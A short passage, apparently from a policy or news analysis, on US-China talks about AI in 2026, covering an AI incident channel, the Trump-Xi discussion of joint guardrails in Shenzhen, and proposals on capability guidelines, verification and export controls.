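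The talks in 2026 have been closer to his approach than to *AI 2040*. In September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

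None of these measures requires either country to disclose how far ahead it is or to give up any of its lead, which probably made them easier to discuss. IFP also wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability, and preparations for verifying them. Friedman's list also includes relaxing export controls in return for Chinese commitments, which would be the first step to directly reduce the United States' lead.
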